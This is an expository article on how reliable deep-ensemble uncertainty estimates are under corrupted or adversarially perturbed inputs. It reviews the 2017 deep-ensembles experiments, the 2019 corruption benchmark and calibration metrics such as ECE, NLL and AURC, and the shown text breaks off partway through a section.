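# How reliable the uncertainty of deep ensembles is when the input is slightly perturbed

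## How an ensemble of networks expresses uncertainty, and what robustness means for it

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task and the same data, each from a different random starting point. The group's answer comes from averaging the networks' predictions. The spread of that average over the possible answers and the differences between the networks are used to estimate how uncertain the answer is. Such estimates matter most where errors are serious and a person could step in. For example, a doctor can look at a scan that a diagnostic model flags as doubtful. In their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard among methods for estimating uncertainty.

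Whether the uncertainty estimate remains reliable when the input changes slightly is a separate question, and the answer depends on what we require of the estimate. Most of the examples below use images because most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### From one network to an ensemble

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. These numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

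p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these is the network's confidence in its predicted class. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the predicted class. The scale of the logits therefore affects confidence but not accuracy, so a network can classify accurately even when its confidence is far too high or too low.

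Training tends to increase the scale of the logits. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by scaling up its logits. They followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on unseen images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its loss on the same images rose, so its probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. They also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, but did not claim to have shown the cause.

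That finding is now nine years old and no longer describes every network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) relays a more persistent concern that networks with rectified linear units (a common building block that outputs zero for negative inputs) tend towards overconfidence on inputs far from the training data because of how they extrapolate. A single network can therefore be overconfident or underconfident on familiar images, and nothing in its training constrains its confidence on unfamiliar ones.

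*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; published at NeurIPS 2017) introduced the ensemble recipe. One picks an architecture and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The standard loss above qualifies. One then trains M networks on the whole training set, each with different random initial weights and the examples in a fresh random order. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel. The recommended M is five. The paper also lists adversarial training (adding deliberately perturbed copies of the training images) as an optional step, and "deep ensemble" below means the version without it.

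Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more data. Random initial weights and a random order of training examples made the members varied enough without resampling.

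To predict, one averages the members' probabilities:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

Averaging the members' predictions guarantees that the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) derives from the convexity of the loss. Suppose three members assign the true class a probability of 0.98 and two assign it 0.03. The members' average loss is 1.41, while the loss of their averaged prediction, 0.6, is only 0.51. The inequality holds for any input, including one that an attacker has altered. But the bound depends on the members' losses on that same input, so the ensemble's loss can still be high if the alteration makes all of them wrong.

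MC dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is a related method that trains only one network, whereas an ensemble trains M. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training. The network runs many times on the same input, with different units off each time, and the outputs are treated as if they came from different ensemble members. Gillis and Trappenberg list two drawbacks. The thinned networks share their weights and closely resemble one another, and the dropout rate controls both the size of the uncertainty and the strength of the regularisation. Most experiments compare ensembles with MC dropout.

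### Doubt within the members and disagreement between them

The standard measure of how unsure the whole ensemble is on an input is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or predictive entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Predictive entropy splits exactly into two parts:

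H(average) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The sum on the right is the mean entropy of the individual members. The rest is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. For an ensemble, knowing the parameters means knowing which of the M members to trust.

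Five members and two classes are enough to show why the split matters.

| Outputs of the five members | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Three give (0.98, 0.02), two give (0.03, 0.97) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0.113 | 0.560 |
| All five give (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

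The ensembles in the top two rows make the same prediction with the same confidence and predictive entropy. Every member in the top row is uncertain about the image, while the members in the middle row are each nearly certain but contradict one another. A perturbation that moved an ensemble from the middle row to the top row would eliminate its disagreement, and monitoring confidence alone would not reveal the change. The bottom row shows that disagreement can also be zero when all the members are certain. If all five are certain of the same wrong answer, neither entropy nor disagreement indicates the error.

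The literature usually calls the mean member entropy *aleatoric* uncertainty, the part due to noise or ambiguity in the data, and calls the disagreement *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that more data could remove. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this labelling is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen class of models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, go further and question both measures and the idea that total uncertainty is the sum of two such parts. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects specific complaints, including that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance, although one would expect it to.

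The alternative which that paper adopts uses variance, one class at a time. Writing p̄ for the average probability of a class:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m across members

In the middle row of the table this gives 0.24 = 0.023 + 0.217, so disagreement accounts for most of the uncertainty in the variance version too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member and the average. This sum equals M times the mutual information, so it is about 2.8 here and, for a fixed M, ranks inputs in the same order as mutual information. Variance and mutual information can rank inputs differently, and either can disagree with predictive entropy, so a result about one of these measures under perturbation may not hold for the others.

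### Regression, and the Bayesian reading

When the target is a number, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², which together describe a Gaussian distribution. The ensemble's prediction is then an equal mixture of M Gaussians, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summarise by its mean and variance:

μ = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

σ² = (1/M) Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ²

The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. As in classification, the first term measures the members' own uncertainty and the second measures their disagreement. If five members predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts 20 degrees with variance 3, of which 1 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 2 from their disagreement.

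Bayesian model averaging also averages the predictions of many networks. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights, updates it on the data to get a posterior, and averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, and researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble approximates it.

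Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the set is correct and averages only because the data have not yet singled it out. An ensemble combines models, which can help even if none of them is correct. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) accepts this distinction but classes deep ensembles as Bayesian, because their members would also converge as data accumulated. It adds that separately trained networks settle in different regions of good solutions, so they can cover the posterior better than Bayesian approximations that explore just one. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021), Hoffmann and Elster describe an ensemble as replacing the posterior with a few spikes, one at each member's weights. They call this approximation crude because it ignores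 the width of the posterior around each spike, and so can seriously understate the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between members. They add a term to account for that width.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* also objects that adding members without limit does not bring an ensemble closer to the true posterior, because every member sits at a local peak. The boldest reply comes from *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025). If the prior is chosen to suit the data best, with no restriction on its shape, it puts all its weight on networks that fit the training set as well as any network can. These networks all fit equally well, so the data do not favour one over another, and the posterior equals the prior. If the ensemble's members are such networks, averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging. The mathematics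 is sound but proves less than the title suggests, because any distribution over best-fitting networks satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore does not show that five particular networks represent the range of plausible ones.

The dispute matters little for perturbed inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee robustness when the test data differ from the training data. One has to measure whether the ensemble's members disagree on an altered image.

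### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. In the standard example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction with confidence p should have probability p of being correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, in proportion to the number of predictions n_b in each:

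ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and the other 40 have confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 (80 per cent) and 24 of the 40 (60 per cent) are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This value depends on the choice of bins, and it doesn't show whether the gap comes from too much confidence or too little.

Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the training loss from earlier, computed on test data. The loss is 0.11 when the true class has a predicted probability of 0.9 and 4.6 when it has 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the total. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), averaged over the classes. For a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) when the first class is correct, it is (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16. Lakshminarayanan and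 colleagues average over the classes, but some papers sum over them instead, which makes the score 1,000 times larger on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, and they also improve with accuracy, so a better score does not necessarily mean better calibration.

The remaining measures depend only on how predictions are ranked by confidence. Suppose a system accepts its most confident predictions and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong, accuracy is 75 per cent whatever the ranking. If the wrong prediction is the least confident, the risks as coverage increases are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it is the most confident, the risks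 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52.

For out-of-distribution inputs (images of a kind absent from the training data), the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two familiar images have entropies of 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

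A model can be well calibrated and still fail entirely to rank its correct predictions above its errors. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero. However, its confidence does not help identify which predictions are wrong, so about 20 per cent of the predictions a system accepts will be errors, whatever share it accepts, and the AURC is about 0.20. A model with the same accuracy that gave every error lower confidence than every correct answer would have an AURC of about 0.02.

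The opposite failure also occurs in practice. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. Each model's confidence ranked the errors within an image, but the models were overconfident wherever the ground truth allowed a check. A correction with two constants for each combination of model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

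Ensembling can improve AURC while worsening calibration. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compares one Vision Transformer, a widely used image classifier, with an ensemble of three on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 80.7 to 82.2 per cent and AURC improved from 5.0 to 4.4 per cent, but ECE worsened from 0.01 to 0.03. (The ECE column carries a per cent sign, though the values look like fractions.) The same happened with an ensemble of four on street scenes, where a model labels every pixel. AURC improved from 0.79 to 0.63 per cent, while ECE rose from 0.51 to 1.58 per cent. Part of the AURC gain reflects fewer errors. On ImageNet, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, brought the ensemble's ECE back to 0.01 and barely changed its AURC. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this rescaling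 leaves accuracy unchanged, so it removes one common source of confusion when comparing models.

### Two kinds of small change

An input can change by accident or by design. A corruption is a change made without reference to the model, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or compression artefacts. The standard test sets apply corruptions artificially. Lafage and colleagues list ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption at five strengths each, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types to small photographs, also at five strengths. The changes range from slight at the lowest strength to obvious at the highest.

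Somebody who wants to change a particular model's output can do much more with much less. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed for that purpose, and its limit is the perturbation budget ε, the most by which any single input value may move. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) lets each colour value shift by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss ℓ responds to each input value and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

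x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time, while keeping the total change within ε.

Random noise of the same size is much weaker because its effects on the loss mostly cancel. For a small change δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of g_i·δ_i, where g_i is the gradient at input value i. If each δ_i has size ε and its sign matches the gradient, every term is positive and the sum is ε Σ|g_i|. With random signs, the typical size of the sum is only ε √(Σ g_i²). If all the g_i were equally large, the matched perturbation would be stronger by the square root of the number of input values, which is 55 for a CIFAR image with 3,072 values and 388 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Real gradients are uneven, so the true factor is smaller, but it is still large enough that good behaviour under noise is weak evidence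 about behaviour under attack.

An attacker can target the uncertainty estimate instead of the predicted class. This uncertainty attack replaces ℓ with predictive entropy or disagreement. It raises the estimate, or lowers it if the sign of the step is reversed, and may leave the predicted label unchanged.

Measured robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test. For an ensemble, this means access to every member, so the attacker can compute gradients through the averaged prediction. In a black-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on substitute models and hopes it also works on the model under test. An experiment that perturbs images against a single member and then tests the whole ensemble lies between the two. It is a weaker test than a full white-box attack, so a good result doesn't show that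 the ensemble would withstand an attacker with access to all the members.

### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" may mean different things in papers on uncertainty estimates. It can mean that the estimate changes only a little when the input changes by no more than ε. It can also mean that the estimate stays calibrated, with confidence falling in step with accuracy as inputs get harder. A third meaning is that confidence still ranks errors below correct answers.

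These demands can conflict. Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent of its images right with an average confidence of 0.9, and a perturbation cuts its accuracy to 30 per cent. If the confidence stays at 0.9 on every image, the estimate is perfectly stable but overstates the success rate by 60 percentage points. If the confidence drops to 0.3 on every image, calibration is perfect, but the estimate has changed a lot under a tiny perturbation and no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence becomes 0.95 for the remaining correct answers and 0.85 for the errors, every correct answer ranks above every error and the estimate has hardly changed, but average confidence is 0.88 against an accuracy of 30 per cent.

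Stability and calibration conflict when a perturbation makes predictions wrong. If the perturbation leaves every prediction correct, a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate need not change, and any large change is a stability failure. An uncertainty attack can cause such a change. It can also ruin the ranking of predictions by confidence without affecting accuracy, by lowering confidence in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones.

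A confidence estimate that is the same for every input is perfectly stable, and it is calibrated on the test set if it equals the accuracy there, but it cannot show which predictions are more likely to be wrong. AURC measures how well confidence ranks the errors, but it also worsens whenever accuracy falls, even if the ranking is as good as before. A single score is therefore seldom enough to judge whether an estimate is robust. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several metrics together, and they say that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of how a method behaves once the data shift.

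The appropriate meaning of robustness depends on how the uncertainty is used. A clinic that sends a radiologist the tenth of its scans with the least confident predictions relies only on the ranking, which would not change if every confidence were too high by the same amount. A vehicle that brakes whenever confidence falls below 0.7 needs that value to correspond to the same accuracy in rain as on the test track.

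## The 2017 experiments that introduced deep ensembles

Researchers had long averaged neural networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether averaging also gives good uncertainty estimates, and compared ensembles with MC dropout and another approximate Bayesian method. The first version of their paper, from 2016, presented ensembling and adversarial training together as enough for well-calibrated estimates. In the algorithm published in 2017, adversarial training is optional.

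### The recipe and the case against resampling

The recipe adds adversarial training to the proper scoring rule and the five members described earlier. Each network computes its own perturbation of an example with the fast gradient sign method. It is then trained to minimise the sum of its losses on the original and the perturbed copy, which keeps the original label. The default budget is 1 per cent of the range of each input value, or 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255, about a third of the 8/255 budget mentioned earlier.

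The argument against resampling the training data is based on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A forest's error has an upper bound that depends on how accurate the trees are and how strongly their predictions correlate. Resampling lowers the correlation but makes each member less accurate. If training has a single best solution, every run on the same data reaches it. Resampling is then worth the loss of accuracy, because the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks have many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different networks even without resampling.

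Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, had measured how resampling the training data affects an ensemble's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single network classified 77.1 per cent of the images correctly. An ensemble of four networks trained on resampled data reached 78.4 per cent, and one of four networks with different random weights reached 80.7. With one architecture on ImageNet, five networks trained on resampled data scored 55.0 per cent, below the single network's 58.9, while random weights gave 64.1. Lee and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to resampled data containing fewer distinct images, because training on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images without duplicates lowered accuracy by a similar amount. That can't be the full explanation, because Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped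 Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from resampling over simpler baselines.

The case for training every member on the same data is weaker when the data set is small. Differences between such members don't reflect how much the predictions would have changed with a different sample. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports that with fewer than 5,000 data points, randomness in the training targets accounted for most of the variance in a network's predictions. Varying only the starting weights does not capture that part of the variance. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) also found clear gains in classification from combining resampling with prior functions, which are fixed random functions added to each member.

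### Regression

The regression tests used ten standard data sets and small networks with one hidden layer. Each member minimised the negative log-likelihood of its Gaussian prediction, with mean μ and variance σ². For one example with target y this is, up to a constant:

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared an ensemble of five such networks with published results for MC dropout and for probabilistic backpropagation, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights. The ensemble had the lowest average NLL on eight of the ten data sets. On the other two, concrete strength and wine quality, MC dropout had a lower NLL, by 0.02 and 0.01, which is far less than the variation between data splits.

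An appendix to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues separates the effect of learning the variance from the effect of ensembling. It includes a common shortcut in which five networks predict only a mean, train on squared error, and use the variance of their five predictions as the uncertainty. The table gives NLL for seven of the data sets. (NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.)

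| Data set | Five networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 | −3.80 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
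| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

Learning the variance made a large difference on every data set except naval propulsion. Using five networks that learn the variance instead of one improved NLL by at most 0.23. On four of the seven data sets, a single such network already beat MC dropout, so ensembling cannot explain the deep ensemble's whole lead over MC dropout.

The ensemble's point predictions were often slightly worse than MC dropout's. Its root mean squared error was higher on eight of the ten data sets (6.03 against 5.23 on concrete, for example), though many of these gaps are small compared with the variation between splits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to the loss. That could happen because, under the formula above, a network can reduce the loss from a large error by predicting a larger variance. An error of 3 gives a loss of 4.5 when σ² is 1 but only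 1.6 when σ² is 9. The appendix partly supports this. Five networks trained on squared error had a lower root mean squared error on six data sets, but on the yacht data theirs was much higher, at 2.78 against 1.58.

The appendix also has the paper's only direct calibration curves, for the task of predicting a song's release year. They compare the share of true values that the prediction intervals should contain, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the share they did contain. With learned variances, the two shares were close. With the squared-error shortcut, the 80 per cent intervals contained only 20 per cent of the true values. The five networks predicted similar means, but the true values varied widely around them, so the networks' disagreement was far too small to serve as the total uncertainty. There is no curve for a single network with a learned variance, so the curves provide little evidence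 about whether ensembling itself improves calibration.

### Classification, and what a lower NLL means

For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet. On the two digit sets, ensembles beat MC dropout on error rate, NLL and Brier score when the number of networks equalled the number of dropout passes. One conference reviewer called this comparison unfair because another dropout pass takes much less computation than training another network, but observed that ensembles still seemed to do better with fewer members.

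ImageNet was the largest test. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained up to ten Inception networks, without adversarial training because of its computing cost.

| Members (M) | Top-1 error (%) | NLL | Brier score (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class given the highest probability is wrong. On all three measures, going from one network to five gave about 88 per cent of the improvement gained by going from one to ten.

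A short calculation explains why the gains shrink. A member's probability for a class is the average over all possible training runs plus a deviation specific to its own run. If the runs are independent, averaging M members leaves the first part unchanged and divides the variance of the second by M. The expected Brier score then has the form A + B/M, where A includes the errors that all runs share. With A = 0.270 and B = 0.047, this formula matches every Brier score in the series to within 0.001. Five members therefore give four-fifths of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring.

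The paper treats lower NLL and Brier scores as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, and describes the MNIST results as showing good calibration. That inference is too quick. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) sets out, both scores split into two parts. Calibration loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the class frequencies actually observed among inputs with the same prediction. Refinement loss is what remains after correcting those probabilities, and it is high when inputs from different classes receive the same prediction. For NLL, the split is:

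expected NLL = KL divergence (calibration loss) + remaining entropy (refinement loss)

Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its NLL is 0.54, of which 0.04 is calibration loss and 0.50 is refinement loss. A second model makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 95 per cent of the time. Its NLL is lower, at 0.29, but its calibration loss is higher, at 0.09. For this reason, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes scores like NLL as being of limited use for measuring calibration directly.

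On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points as NLL fell, but the paper reports neither ECE nor a calibration curve for any classifier. Calibration may therefore have improved, stayed the same or even become somewhat worse. The ensemble of three Vision Transformers described earlier became more accurate while its ECE rose. The series also includes no larger single network for comparison, an issue that *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) examines.

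### Images from unseen classes

A classifier trained on digits has no correct answer for a picture of a letter, so its prediction should be spread over the classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in images of the same size. They also trained networks on the house numbers in SVHN and tested them on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained only on dogs and tested on everything else.

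In the two tests that included MC dropout, the ensemble had higher predictive entropy on unfamiliar images than MC dropout did. On NotMNIST, entropy rose much faster with M for the ensemble than for MC dropout, which still gave many letters an entropy near zero. Both methods kept entropy low on the familiar digits. On ImageNet, larger ensembles were also more uncertain than smaller ones about the images without dogs. The evidence consists of histograms, with no AUROC to measure how often an unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a familiar one.

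The ensemble members disagreed least on the letter I and some forms of J, which look like the digit 1, and more on letters unlike any digit. This is sensible for a digit classifier, but it means that disagreement can fail to reveal an unfamiliar image if it looks enough like something in the training data.

The last experiment mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters and kept only predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold. Every prediction on a letter counted as an error. For example, if 100 correctly classified digits and 40 letters pass a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on the accepted images is 71 per cent. If only 10 letters pass, it is 91 per cent. Accuracy with MC dropout remained low even at high thresholds, but it was much higher with the ensembles.

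These curves reflect practical use better than NLL does, but they do not show how many predictions pass each threshold, so a model could score well by being confident about very few images. The accuracy also depends on the proportion of letters in the mixture, and a hospital or car maker will rarely know the equivalent proportion in advance.

### What adversarial training added on clean data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were interested in adversarial training mainly as a way to smooth predictions, and less as a defence. When a network is trained only on the original examples, its predictions can change sharply for inputs very close to them. Adding a perturbed copy with the same label raises the probability of that label in a small neighbourhood. Ideally, training would include copies perturbed in every direction, but there are 2^D ways to move each of D input values up or down by ε, or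 about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Training uses only the combination given by the fast gradient sign method, because the prediction is least smooth in that direction.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compared adversarial training with random-sign perturbations on MNIST, and adversarial training gave better results. It improved the scores at every ensemble size, and it made entropy on NotMNIST rise slightly faster as networks were added. On SVHN it helped a little with a single network, but the benefit shrank as more were added. The paper suggested that adversarial training may hardly move the boundaries between classes that are already well separated, but left open whether this applied to SVHN.

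In regression, adversarial training brought no significant benefit overall, and on the naval propulsion data it worsened a single network's NLL from −5.65 to −4.08. A reviewer of the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called adversarial training its weakest part because the link between smoothness and calibration was vague. The objection is fair, since predictions can vary smoothly with the input and still be overconfident. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with ordinary data augmentation, such as random cropping, which the published experiments do not include. In the published version, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude only that adversarial training helps on some data sets and some measures.

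All these results come from unperturbed test images, since the experiments used perturbed images only for training. They therefore do not show how altering a test image by even 1 per cent would affect an ensemble's confidence or the disagreement among its members. The paper calls ensembles more robust than MC dropout in the sense that they make fewer confident errors on unfamiliar classes, such as the NotMNIST letters. Its discussion describes adversarial examples as a particularly hard kind of out-of-distribution input and refers to other researchers' work on them.

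## Calibration on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images

Unlike images from unseen classes, corrupted images keep their correct labels, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. Researchers can therefore measure how far accuracy falls and check whether confidence falls with it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared seven methods this way in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), and much of the reputation of deep ensembles for robustness comes from their results. Lakshminarayanan, who had introduced deep ensembles, co-wrote the paper.

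### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They applied 16 types of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

The four main methods were a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout with 128 passes per image, and an ensemble of ten networks. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which the researchers fitted on clean held-out images. They also tried variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight, and variants that need less compute because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

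Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption became more severe. The methods had similarly low ECE on mildly corrupted images, and the ensemble had the lowest ECE on severely corrupted ones. The paper plots each severity level separately, but its tables give quartiles over all the corrupted versions of a test set. The 25th percentile roughly represents mild corruption, and the 75th represents severe corruption.

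| Data set, measure and percentile | Single network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE, 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE, 50th | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE, 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ECE, 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, ECE, 50th | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
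| ImageNet, ECE, 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier, 25th | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier, 75th | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.633 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet, Brier, 25th | 0.553 | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.503 |
| ImageNet, Brier, 75th | 0.914 | 0.899 | 0.922 | 0.835 |

(These Brier scores must be sums over the classes, because an average over ten classes cannot exceed 0.2.)

At the 75th percentile, the ensemble's ECE was 62 per cent lower than the single network's on CIFAR-10 and 68 per cent lower on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced ECE much less at that percentile, although it did better than the ensemble at the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10. The ensemble had the best Brier score throughout, but that score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

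Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks under increasing Gaussian blur and found that five networks gave most of the benefit. They also doubled the number of filters in the single network, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high severity. They took this as a sign that the ensemble's better calibration was not simply due to its greater capacity.

The methods ranked differently on MNIST, where the researchers rotated and shifted the digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier scores under large shifts. It was hard to get working on ImageNet. Results on MNIST, which made up a good part of the 2017 evidence, are therefore a poor guide to how methods rank on photographs.

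### Text and advertising data

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. They tested it on posts about the other ten topics and on sentences from an unrelated corpus. Only the ensemble had consistently higher predictive entropy on the unfamiliar topics, and it had the highest accuracy at a given confidence threshold. But the unfamiliar posts and sentences have no correct label among the ten classes, so the experiment resembles the 2017 tests on unseen classes more than tests on blurred or noisy images.

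The advertising data are closer to a corruption test. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, with 37 million examples and 26 categorical features such as codes for the page or the device. The researchers gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, and raised that probability to make the corruption more severe.

The ensemble had the best Brier score until the probability passed 60 per cent, when MC dropout overtook it. The ensemble's ECE, though, was no better than a single network's (0.141 against 0.135 at the 75th percentile, with 0.116 for MC dropout). The calibration component of the Brier score was better for the ensemble over most of the range, so the two calibration measures give conflicting results. At all three quartiles, ECE was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction. The evidence that ensembles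 stay better calibrated under corruption is therefore much stronger for images than for this kind of data.

### Why a fixed correction fails and averaging helps

With two classes, a network's confidence depends only on the difference d between its two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

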